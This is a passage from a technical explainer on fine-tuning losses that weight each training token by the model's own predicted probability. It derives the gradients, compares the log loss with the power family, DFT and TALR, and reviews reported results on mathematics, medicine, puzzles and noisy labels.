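# Training objectives that weight each example by the model's own confidence

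## How one training example changes a language model

A confidence-weighted training objective is a loss function for fine-tuning a language model that weights each example according to the probability the model already assigns to the example's answer. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and trains it on a much smaller set of examples to teach it a task, a style or some new facts. Most of what the model has already learned is worth keeping, but some of it is wrong, and the examples can be wrong too. When the model and an example disagree, the weighting determines which one to favour. It is still an open question when favouring the model improves the result and when it only preserves the model's mistakes.

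### Tokens, probabilities and stages of training

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

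In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and for each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure on prompts paired with good responses from people or a stronger model. At every position, the model receives the true earlier tokens of the response instead of its own guesses, so a 300-token response gives 300 separate predictions, each with one right answer. That right answer is the target, and the probability the model gives it is the target probability, p. The model's prior is what it already predicts before a given round of fine-tuning.

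In reinforcement learning from a reward, the model generates its own responses instead of learning from target text. A scoring rule or a second model grades the responses, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a constraint, these updates can move the model far from where it started. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual constraint, a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, called a reference model. Reference models also have uses outside reinforcement learning. Developers now combine and repeat these training stages in many ways, so the starting model for a fine-tuning run may come straight from pretraining or may already have had several rounds of other training.

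### The gradient of the log loss

Both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning normally minimise the log loss, −log p, also known as cross-entropy or negative log likelihood. It is 0.1 when the target has probability 0.9, and 2.3 when it has probability 0.1. To see what the loss does to the model, write it in terms of the logits $z$, with $y$ for the target:

$$L = -\log p = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

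Now differentiate with respect to any one logit $z_k$. The sum contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the softmax probability $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1, and only when $k$ is the target. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1 \ \text{ for the target}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \ \text{ for every other token.}$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, in proportion to the step size. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the target. The logits then change by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9 times the step size. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than would be used in practice, the new probabilities are about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. The second token's probability rises slightly even though its logit falls, because the first token's logit falls much further.

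An example's push is the amount it moves the target's logit, 1 − p. A target with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and a target with probability 0.1 gets nine times as much. The push under the standard loss therefore already depends on the model's prior, and it is largest where the prior and the data disagree most. The push can't exceed 1, whereas the loss has no upper limit. When the target's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss triples, but the push rises only from 0.9 to 0.999.

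How strongly a dataset pushes the model at the start of fine-tuning depends heavily on the subject. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean target probability before fine-tuning. On mathematical solutions it was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. On medical reasoning it was about 0.50, and on puzzles of a kind absent from pretraining data about 0.01. Since the push is 1 minus p, the average push per token starts at roughly 0.2 for the mathematical data and almost at the maximum for the puzzles.

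### From logits to shared weights

Training changes a logit only by changing weights, which the model also uses for every other prediction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the effect of one training step on another input into three factors. The first is the gradient derived above, which acts as a force. The second measures how similar the two inputs are to the network, meaning how far their logits depend on the same weights in the same way. The third corrects for what the model already predicts on the other input. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, a single step on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but has almost no effect on a picture of a 0.

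Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of spillover in text in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 unusual passages, one of which links the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion, and trained a model on one passage at a time by including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on the vermilion passage, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water and human skin. Of the measurements they took before training, the probability of the keyword in its passage best predicted the spillover. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the keyword spread to unrelated sentences; above that, it mostly did not. The first push is nearly the same size on both sides of this threshold (0.99 at a probability of one in a hundred and 0.9999 at one in ten thousand), so its size cannot explain the difference. A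 more likely explanation is that a very improbable keyword receives a nearly full push for more steps.

Improbable targets also tend to produce large changes in the weights. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of the gradient over all the weights is at least a constant times 1 − p, provided that the weights can move the logits in every direction. This is only a lower bound, so a probable token can still have a large gradient. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured the gradient over all parameters during reinforcement learning and found that its size was roughly proportional to 1 − p. This dominance is not necessarily a defect. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rare low-probability tokens again contributed most of the gradient, and leaving them out of reinforcement learning made the trained model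 worse.

### Gates, entropy and calibration

Replacing −log p with another decreasing function f(p) can change the balance. The target's probability changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the push on that logit becomes −f′(p) · p · (1 − p). The factor −f′(p) · p is the gate, the number by which the new loss multiplies the push of the log loss. The gate is 1 for the log loss and p for the loss 1 − p. Both losses belong to a family whose gate is p raised to a power α. With the loss 1 − p, the three logits in the example above would move by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09 instead of −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9, which keeps their movements in the same proportions. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a weight that is never negative can shrink or enlarge the pull towards the target but cannot reverse it.

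A gate can also depend on something other than p, and the commonest choice is entropy, which measures how spread out the whole prediction is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

When the target token has probability 0.1, the log loss pushes its logit up by 0.9, however the remaining probability is distributed. If nine other tokens have probability 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.3 and the loss pushes each of their logits down by 0.1. If one other token has the remaining 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 and the loss pushes that token's logit down by 0.9. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the log loss updates a model more gently when it is uncertain, but this is not true of the target's logit.

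Low entropy means that the model is sure, not that it is right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time on answers to which it gives probability 0.7. Freshly pretrained models are fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports good calibration on short answers for nearly all the pretrained models it tested, including some with under a billion parameters, but letting them reason before answering badly worsened it on mathematics. Later training often harms calibration too. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback do so even while accuracy improves. The p that a gate relies on is therefore a better guide to correctness in a freshly pretrained model than in a heavily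 trained assistant.

Even perfect calibration would not show whether a particular answer is right. When a calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 0.9, one in ten of them is wrong. If the labels are right, those wrong answers are exactly the ones that differ from the labels.

### What a low target probability can mean

A model might give a target a probability of 0.02 for several reasons. The label may be wrong, as when the training text names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model gives Canberra a high probability. The model may lack the information, as when the text names the mayor of a small town of which the model has no record. The wording may differ harmlessly, as when the text opens with "Certainly" and the model would have started with the answer. Or the model may be confidently wrong, as when the text names Canberra and the model gives Sydney a high probability.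 In all four cases, the log loss applies a push of 0.98 and the loss 1 − p applies a push of about 0.02.

Wrong labels are common in data annotated by many people. *REALM* (2026) models each annotator as having their own probability of being right, and notes that standard fine-tuning ignores who supplied each label. An annotator who guesses therefore counts as much as an expert, and the model learns the guesses.

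*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that after learning them they make more mistakes about things they used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this with 8,000 questions that a model reliably answered correctly beforehand and 8,000 that it never did. Accuracy on a separate set of familiar facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained the model on the familiar questions alone, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

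However, novelty alone was not enough to cause forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues also taught the model invented facts about places. Forgetting rose sharply with the number of facts when the places had realistic names, but there was almost none when the names were random strings of characters, even after a million facts. The amount of forgetting a new fact causes seems to depend on how much the fact's representation overlaps with what the model already stores, which p does not measure.

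The evidence that improbable tokens are often harmless variations in wording comes mainly from *ProFit*. Liu and colleagues had one language model sort the tokens of reference answers into those that carry the reasoning and those that are interchangeable style, then looked up the probability that a second model gave each token. Most of the low-probability tokens were interchangeable. This is good evidence about the average improbable token in such answers, but weaker evidence about any particular one, because some tokens that carry the reasoning also had low probabilities. Variations in wording also make entropy a less reliable measure of uncertainty. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) shows that a prediction can look uncertain merely because it divides its probability between "Paris" and "paris".

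Confident errors are common enough to matter. In *HACK* (2025), between 9 and 43 per cent of false answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and argues that training would produce some false answers even without them. A model has most to gain from examples that correct its confident errors, but a weight that falls close to zero when the model gives the target a low probability removes nearly all of their effect on training.

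No function of p can separate the four cases, because p is the same in each. Entropy helps with some of them, since a model that never learned who the mayor is may spread its probability over many names. But the model may also be confident anyway. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found models overconfident about individuals they had never learned about. Entropy can't separate the two Australian examples, because in both the model is nearly certain and the target is improbable. They differ only in whether the model's prediction or the target is the real capital, and telling them apart requires information from outside the prediction.

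## Losses that push less on improbable answers

A developer who cannot tell the four cases apart can still guess which is most common. If most improbable targets in a dataset are wrong labels or harmless variations in wording, a loss that pushes less on all improbable targets should do more good than harm, even though it also does much less to correct confident errors. Several losses reduce the push using only p, and they differ mainly in how steeply it falls as the target becomes less probable.

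### The power family

The power family makes that steepness adjustable with a single number, α:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

At α = 1 this is the loss 1 − p. As α approaches 0, it becomes the log loss, because $p^\alpha$ is then approximately 1 + α log p. The slope of the loss is $-p^{\alpha-1}$. Multiplying by −p gives the gate, $p^\alpha$, and the push on the target's logit is therefore

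$$p^\alpha (1 - p).$$

The factor $p^\alpha$ is small for improbable targets and $1-p$ is small for probable ones, so the push peaks in between, at p = α/(α + 1), where its derivative, $\alpha p^{\alpha-1} - (\alpha+1)p^\alpha$, is zero. For the log loss (α → 0), the peak is at p = 0, where the push approaches 1. For the loss 1 − p (α = 1), the push peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At α = 10, it peaks at only 0.035, when p = 0.91.

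| α | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 | Peak at p = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| 1 (loss 1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 0.91 |

The log loss pushes a target with probability p = 0.01 about ten times as hard as one with p = 0.9. The loss 1 − p roughly reverses this ratio. It still raises the improbable target's probability, but so weakly that the model takes far longer to learn it. At α = 10, the target contributes almost nothing to training.

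In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues call a loss prior-leaning if it puts most of its push on targets to which the model already assigns high probability, and prior-averse if it puts most on improbable ones. They prove that a convex loss pushes hardest at a target probability of 0.5 or below, and a concave loss at 0.5 or above. In this family, the loss is convex when α is at most 1.

### Earlier uses of the same weights

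The family predates the fine-tuning of large language models. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed it in 2018 as generalized cross-entropy, for training image classifiers on data with wrong labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues note in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) that the family and generalized cross-entropy coincide for α between 0 and 1.

Its resistance to wrong labels is easiest to see at α = 1. Suppose that there are K classes and that a careless annotator replaces a fraction ε of the labels with other classes chosen at random. Whatever the model predicts, the values of 1 − p for the K classes always add up to K − 1. The expected loss is then a constant plus

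$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\right)(1 - p),$$

where p is the probability of the true class. The noise shrinks the loss but leaves its minimum in the same place, provided ε is below (K − 1)/K. The log loss has no such protection, since its minimum moves to the probabilities that match the noisy labels. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted intermediate values of α because the loss 1 − p trained poorly on harder image datasets, even though it tolerated noise well.

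Two methods for text generation use similar weights but derive them differently. GOLD (Pang and He, 2021) treats reference texts as demonstrations for reinforcement learning. It assumes that every demonstration is equally likely, so the correction for training on text that the model didn't sample becomes the model's own probability. TaiLr (Ji et al., 2023) starts from total variation distance, which measures the difference between two distributions and equals 1 − p when there is one right answer. It multiplies the log loss by p/(γ + (1 − γ)p), which is p when γ is 1 and leaves the log loss unchanged when γ is 0.

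### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, applied the weight p to the fine-tuning of large language models and called the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). Their argument starts from the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, which averages the gradient of each generated response's log-probability, multiplied by its reward. They put supervised fine-tuning into the same form by writing the reference answer as y* and summing over every response y the model could give:

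$$\nabla \log p(y^*) = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p(y)}\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses. Each response has a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and an extra weight of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the reference. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation, because it is 100 when p is 0.01.

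The identity is correct, and it shows how the two objectives differ. Without the factor 1/p, the expression becomes the gradient of p itself, the probability that the model would produce the reference. The identity does not show that the log loss produces enormous gradients. A model that gives the reference a probability of 0.01 would generate it about once in a hundred attempts, and the weight of 100 exactly offsets that rarity. Supervised fine-tuning never draws those samples, and its gradient with respect to any logit stays below 1 in magnitude.

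The one-line change to the training code multiplies each token's log loss by the token's current probability and treats that factor as a constant during differentiation. The gradient of the log loss is −∇p/p, so multiplying by p leaves −∇p, which is the gradient of the loss 1 − p. Holding the factor constant is essential because the full derivative of −p log p changes sign at p = 1/e, about 0.37, and below that point training would make the target less probable.

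DFT weights each token separately, but its derivation from the policy gradient rewards the whole response. Following the derivation would mean weighting each response by its total probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. For 300 tokens with probability 0.8 each, that is about 10⁻²⁹. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses in this way, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8 per cent on mathematics tests, against 15.9 before training. With a weight for each token, it averaged 31.6. The per-token version instead maximises the expected number of reference tokens the model would get right when shown the correct text so far.

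Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset, then measured their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem. Every model had a higher average with DFT than with the log loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 18.0 per cent with the log loss. Llama 3.2 3B started at 1.2 per cent and reached 3.2 per cent with the log loss and 4.7 per cent with DFT.

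They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a cleaner set of solutions, from which an automatic checker had removed wrong answers. The model then scored 29.2 per cent with the log loss and 38.2 with DFT, so the gap shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0. The two datasets differ in other ways, including who wrote the solutions, but the change suggests that DFT gains partly by ignoring bad solutions. The rest of the gain likely comes from ignoring harmless differences in wording. After DFT training, the training tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

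On factual questions, however, the log loss did better than DFT. Training with the log loss raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT tends to reinforce answers the model already gives high probability, and they recommend the log loss for teaching new facts.

### Thresholds and TALR

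A hard threshold is a cruder gate that equals 1 for targets above a chosen probability and 0 for those below. With a threshold of 0.2 and the log loss, a target with probability 0.21 gets its full push of 0.79 and a target with probability 0.19 gets none. The excluded tokens can still become more probable, because training on the others changes parameters that affect all tokens. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on tokens with probability above 0.2, and the share of tokens above that threshold grew between the first and second passes through the data.

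The same authors propose a smoother gate, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). They choose weights $w_i$ for the tokens, adding up to 1, that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i(-\log p_i) + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i.$$

The first sum is smallest when all the weight is on the token with the lowest loss. The second penalises that concentration, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the solution, each weight is proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. TALR uses $p^{1/\tau}$ itself as the gate, which is the power family's gate with α = 1/τ.

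TALR, however, recomputes α at each step by setting τ to the median of the responses' average losses in the current batch. If that median is 2, then α is 0.5 and a target with probability 0.1 keeps about a third of its push. If the median is 0.25, then α is 4 and the same target's weight would be 0.0001, but TALR sets a minimum weight to stop it from falling that far. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a minimum of 0.01 when it runs TALR for comparison. TALR therefore relies more on the prior when the model already predicts the data well, and increasingly so as training lowers the loss.

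Lin and colleagues wanted to limit forgetting. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, whose questions ask for a medical calculation from a patient's notes, then tested them on general mathematics, programming and instruction following. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Learning rate | Loss | Medical calculation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Log loss | 55.8 | 38.1 |
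| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | TALR | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Log loss | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR preserved 12 points of general ability and lost less than 2 points of medical accuracy. Keeping the log loss and cutting the learning rate to a fifth preserved 31 points and lost a little over 2. Once the rate was low, TALR reduced medical accuracy by more than it raised general ability. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend lowering the learning rate first and adding TALR only if the balance is still unsatisfactory. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found the same trade-off in ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, where higher rates could teach more of the new task but caused much greater loss of the old abilities. A gate that appears to prevent forgetting needs to be compared with the log loss at a lower learning rate as well as at the same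 one.

MedCalc also shows that a gate can suppress tokens the model needs to learn. The models already gave most tokens of the reference solutions a probability close to 1, yet they did badly on the task. One of the few improbable tokens was the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg", which converts a dose of a drug to its equivalent in morphine. If that number is wrong, everything calculated from it is wrong too.

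### Strong and weak priors

DFT's success on mathematics and failure on facts suggest that the best loss depends on how much the model already knows. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues tested this on eight models and 27 benchmarks. For mathematics, they used 67,000 worked solutions and models with extensive mathematical pretraining, and for medicine, 23,000 examples of medical reasoning. For a subject absent from pretraining, they generated 40,000 figfont puzzles, in which the model must read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Each model went through its data once. The scores below are averages over benchmarks for mathematics and medicine, and the percentage of exact matches for the puzzles.

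| Subject and model | Mean p before training | Untrained | Log loss | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

On mathematics, a log loss with a threshold at 0.2 did about as well as the loss 1 − p. It was slightly better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 38.2, and slightly worse for the other three models. The threshold removes the improbable targets but leaves the push on the remaining tokens at full strength, so removing those targets was enough to produce the gain.

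The near-tie in medicine holds only for the averages. With Llama 3.1 8B, the loss 1 − p was 13 points ahead on one of the ten benchmarks and 10 points behind on another.

The puzzle results vary more between models than the averages in other subjects do. Only Qwen2.5-7B learned the puzzles to any extent, and none of the other models got above 1.4 per cent with either loss. Qwen2.5-7B also started with a mean target probability several times theirs. Results in low-resource languages support the same conclusion better. Li and colleagues trained two models on 95,000 instructions in seven languages, including Wolof, Yoruba and Nepali. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.1 per cent to 16.1 with the log loss and to 11.5 with 1 − p. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.7 per cent to 16.2 with the log loss and to 13.3 with 1 − p. The log loss did better than 1 − p in every language for both models.

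As α increased, accuracy on mathematics rose until α was about 1 and then stayed roughly level up to 10. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell rapidly as α approached 1.

To find out which tokens were responsible, Li and colleagues ranked the mathematical training tokens by the probability that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave them before training, then trained on only those above or below a chosen percentile. They did this with the log loss, with 1 − p, and with log(1 − p), whose push is p. Training only on improbable tokens hurt accuracy with all three losses. Most of the damage from the log loss came from the least probable tenth of tokens. Training on only the most probable tenth gave the best results overall.

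The model already predicted those tokens almost with certainty, so that last result suggests that much of the gain comes from making existing abilities more reliable rather than from teaching new mathematics. The way Li and colleagues tested the models fits this explanation. For mathematics they sampled answers at temperature 1, drawing each token in proportion to its probability. A long solution gives the model many chances to draw a poor token, and a loss that concentrates probability on the leading candidate makes such draws less likely. For medicine and the puzzles they used temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token, so the loss has no such advantage there. Part of the contrast between the subjects could therefore come from the decoding, but not all of it, because a difference in temperature would not explain why 1 − p did much worse than the log loss on the puzzles.

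Comparing model sizes might be a cleaner test, because the prior can improve while the data stay the same. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the advantage of 1 − p grew steadily from the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 32 billion. On general instructions, a judge compared models trained with the two losses and preferred the 1 − p answers 41.0 per cent of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 per cent at 7 billion and 57.5 per cent at 14 billion, after a correction for length. But in this second experiment the learning rate also fell, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then 10⁻⁶, and the batch size fell from 8 to 2, so the preference may depend on model size, the training settings or both.

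Results on code resemble those on mathematics, though the gaps are smaller. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, averaged 74.7 per cent with the log loss and 77.8 with 1 − p. Wu and colleagues tested three models on problems in eight programming languages, and each model had a higher average with DFT. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B, for example, averaged 39.1 per cent with the log loss and 41.8 with DFT.

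### Wrong labels and learning rates

*Beyond Log Likelihood* also contains a theorem that appears to explain the pattern. At the first instant of training, 1 − p improves accuracy faster than the log loss if the model is strong, and more slowly if it is weak. A weak model in the theorem gives every token the same probability. A strong model must give the true token and the labelled token a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70 per cent of cases. The proof assumes that the weights can move every logit equally easily and independently, which rules out the spillover between tokens that causes much of the forgetting in practice.

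The proof for strong models needs one more condition, that enough of the labels are wrong. A small example shows why. Suppose that there are two candidate tokens and the model gives the true one a probability of 0.9. When the label is right, the log loss pushes the true token up by 0.1 and the loss 1 − p pushes it up by 0.09. When the label is wrong, the log loss pushes the false token up by 0.9, and 1 − p again pushes by 0.09. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the average push towards the truth is

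$$0.1 - \varepsilon \ \text{ for the log loss}, \qquad 0.09 - 0.18\,\varepsilon \ \text{ for } 1 - p.$$

The loss 1 − p has the higher average once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If the model gives the true token a probability of only 0.1, the average for the log loss becomes 0.9 − ε, while the average for 1 − p stays the same. The log loss then has the higher average unless almost 99 per cent of the labels are wrong. If every label is right, the log loss has the higher average however good the model is.

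So a strong prior justifies preferring 1 − p only if the data also contain targets that are worse than the model's own predictions. The theorem allows only one true token at each position, so a harmless alternative wording counts as a wrong label. In a long worked solution, such alternatives could easily make up more than 1.2 per cent of the tokens, even if the mathematics is correct.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of label quality separately from the strength of the model's prior. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which it already scored 82 per cent. With the original labels, training with the log loss raised accuracy to 95.0 per cent, and training with 1 − p raised it to 93.4. After they added some wrong labels, accuracy with 1 − p was still 91.6 per cent, but accuracy with the log loss fell to 27.0. The starting model and the questions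 were the same, so only the labels can explain the reversal. The size of the fall calls for some caution, because 27 per cent is close to guessing among four options. Li and colleagues describe the added noise as small, and a little random mislabelling would not normally destroy what a model already knows.

The choice of learning rate could also distort these comparisons, because a gate reduces the average push as well as redistributing it. With the loss 1 − p, the push is p(1 − p), a concave function, so its average over tokens cannot exceed its value at the mean probability. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, the average push at the start is 0.19 with the log loss and at most 0.154 with 1 − p. For Qwen2.5-7B on the puzzles, it is 0.93 with the log loss and at most 0.065 with 1 − p, which is at least fourteen times smaller. Li and colleagues tried a range of rates on one model per subject,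 saw little change between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and then generally used the same rate for both losses rather than tuning it for each loss and model.

The learning rate is unlikely to explain DFT's advantage on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at four learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and DFT did better at all of them. Both groups also used AdamW, which helps make the comparison fair. It divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so shrinking all the gradients uniformly has little effect on the updates.

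Too little training does not seem to explain the puzzle result either. Besides exact matches, Li and colleagues scored how closely the characters of each answer resembled the right word. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9 before training, 82.5 after training with the log loss and 10.2 after training with 1 − p. If the gate had only made the steps too small, the score would have stayed near 44.9, but training moved the model away from the right answers. A plausible reason is that the few tokens probable enough to receive much push were parts of the answer the model could guess without reading the puzzle.

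Li and colleagues suggest that developers measure the mean target probability on the new data before choosing a loss. They add that predicted probability is only a proxy for ability, and that it can mislead when a model is badly calibrated or confidently wrong. It can also mislead in more ordinary cases, such as MedCalc. Most tokens in the MedCalc solutions were highly probable from the start, which by this measure indicates a strong prior and favours a prior-leaning loss. But those tokens were mainly the predictable parts of the reasoning, and the models' gaps were in a few improbable ones, such as the conversion factor.

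## How long an improbable answer takes to learn

Each training step raises the target's probability, which changes the next push. With the loss 1 − p, the pushes on an improbable target start tiny and grow as training goes on, so a developer might hope to match the log loss by training for longer. In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, Lin and Ie (2026) calculate that this can take five times or a thousand times as long, depending on the target's starting probability.

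### The speed of learning

Lin and Ie use the power family but write its exponent as 1 − q, so their q is 1 − α. They treat training as gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights θ move continuously against the gradient. For one example whose right answer has probability p,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla f_\alpha(p) = p^{\alpha-1}\,\nabla p = p^{\alpha} s, \qquad s = \nabla \log p.$$

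The vector s is the score. Its length measures how sensitive log p is to the weights. Since ∇p equals p times s, the probability itself grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \nabla p \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = p^{1+\alpha}\,\lVert s \rVert^2.$$

The factor $p^\alpha$ is the gate. The remaining factor of $p$ appears with every loss, because when $p$ is small, a given rise in $\log p$ raises $p$ only slightly.

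If the score keeps a length of 1, the time to go from a starting probability $p_0$ to a target level δ is

$$T = \int_{p_0}^{\delta} \frac{du}{u^{1+\alpha}} = \frac{p_0^{-\alpha} - \delta^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

or log(δ/p₀) for the log loss. For small p₀, the time therefore grows as log(1/p₀) with the log loss and as 1/p₀ with the loss 1 − p. These are the times to reach a probability of 0.5:

| Starting probability | Log loss | α = 0.5 | Loss 1 − p |
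|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 98 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 | 197 | 9,998 |

With the log loss, every tenfold increase in a small probability takes 2.3 units of time. With the loss 1 − p, the increase from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes 9,000 of the 9,998 units needed in total.

A higher learning rate cannot make up the difference, because it speeds up every example by the same factor. To match the log loss, 1 − p would need a rate 5 times as high for an answer that starts at 0.1, 25 times as high for one that starts at 0.01, and almost 1,200 times as high for one that starts at 0.0001. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW don't solve this either because, as Lin and Ie point out, they rescale the updates for each weight, not for each example.

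### What the calculation leaves out

The score's length varies, although the formula treats it as 1. Lin and Ie's theorems require only that the length stay below some constant, which guarantees that learning is at least as slow as the formula implies, up to a fixed factor. If the length also stays above some positive constant, learning is no slower than the formula implies, again up to a fixed factor. This second condition fails as p approaches 1, so they measure the time only until p reaches 0.5 or a lower value. In the simplest case, a choice between two answers controlled by a single number, the score has length 1 − p. Starting from p = 0.01, the learning times are then 5.6 for the log loss and 108 for the loss 1 − p, instead of 3.9 and 98.

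The comparison between losses is more reliable than the times themselves. For a single example, all the losses in the family have the same gradient direction, so the weights follow the same path at different speeds. Comparing two different answers is less reliable, because even at the same p, the model learns one answer nine times as fast as the other if its score vector is three times as long.

The single-example setting also leaves out how other examples change the shared weights. In this setting p never falls, whereas on the figfont puzzles in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, training with 1 − p moved a model away from the right words. Lin and Ie extend the lower limit to many examples trained together, but they prove only that no example can reach the target level before the time the formula gives for the easiest one. If most tokens in a dataset start out probable, we can infer almost nothing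 from this limit about the improbable ones. Their probabilities may rise early because similar examples pull them up, or late because conflicting examples can slow learning with any loss in the family.

When more than one answer to a question earns reward, training can at first make the best answer less probable. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study reinforcement learning that starts with nearly all the probability on a mediocre answer. The basic update raises each answer's logit by its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average. For example, the favourite might have probability 0.98 and reward 0.5, the best answer probability 0.001 and reward 1, and a bad answer the remaining 0.019 and reward 0. The favourite beats the average reward of 0.491 by only 0.009, but its logit still rises about seventeen times as fast as the best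 answer's, and the best answer's probability falls at first. This cannot happen when only one answer earns any reward, which is the case Lin and Ie analyse. To speed up the escape from the mediocre answer, Mei and Osband weight each term by its surprisal, −log p, as well as by its advantage over the average. In the limiting version they analyse, the escape time then grows only logarithmically with how badly the model started.

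### Correcting errors and fitting noise

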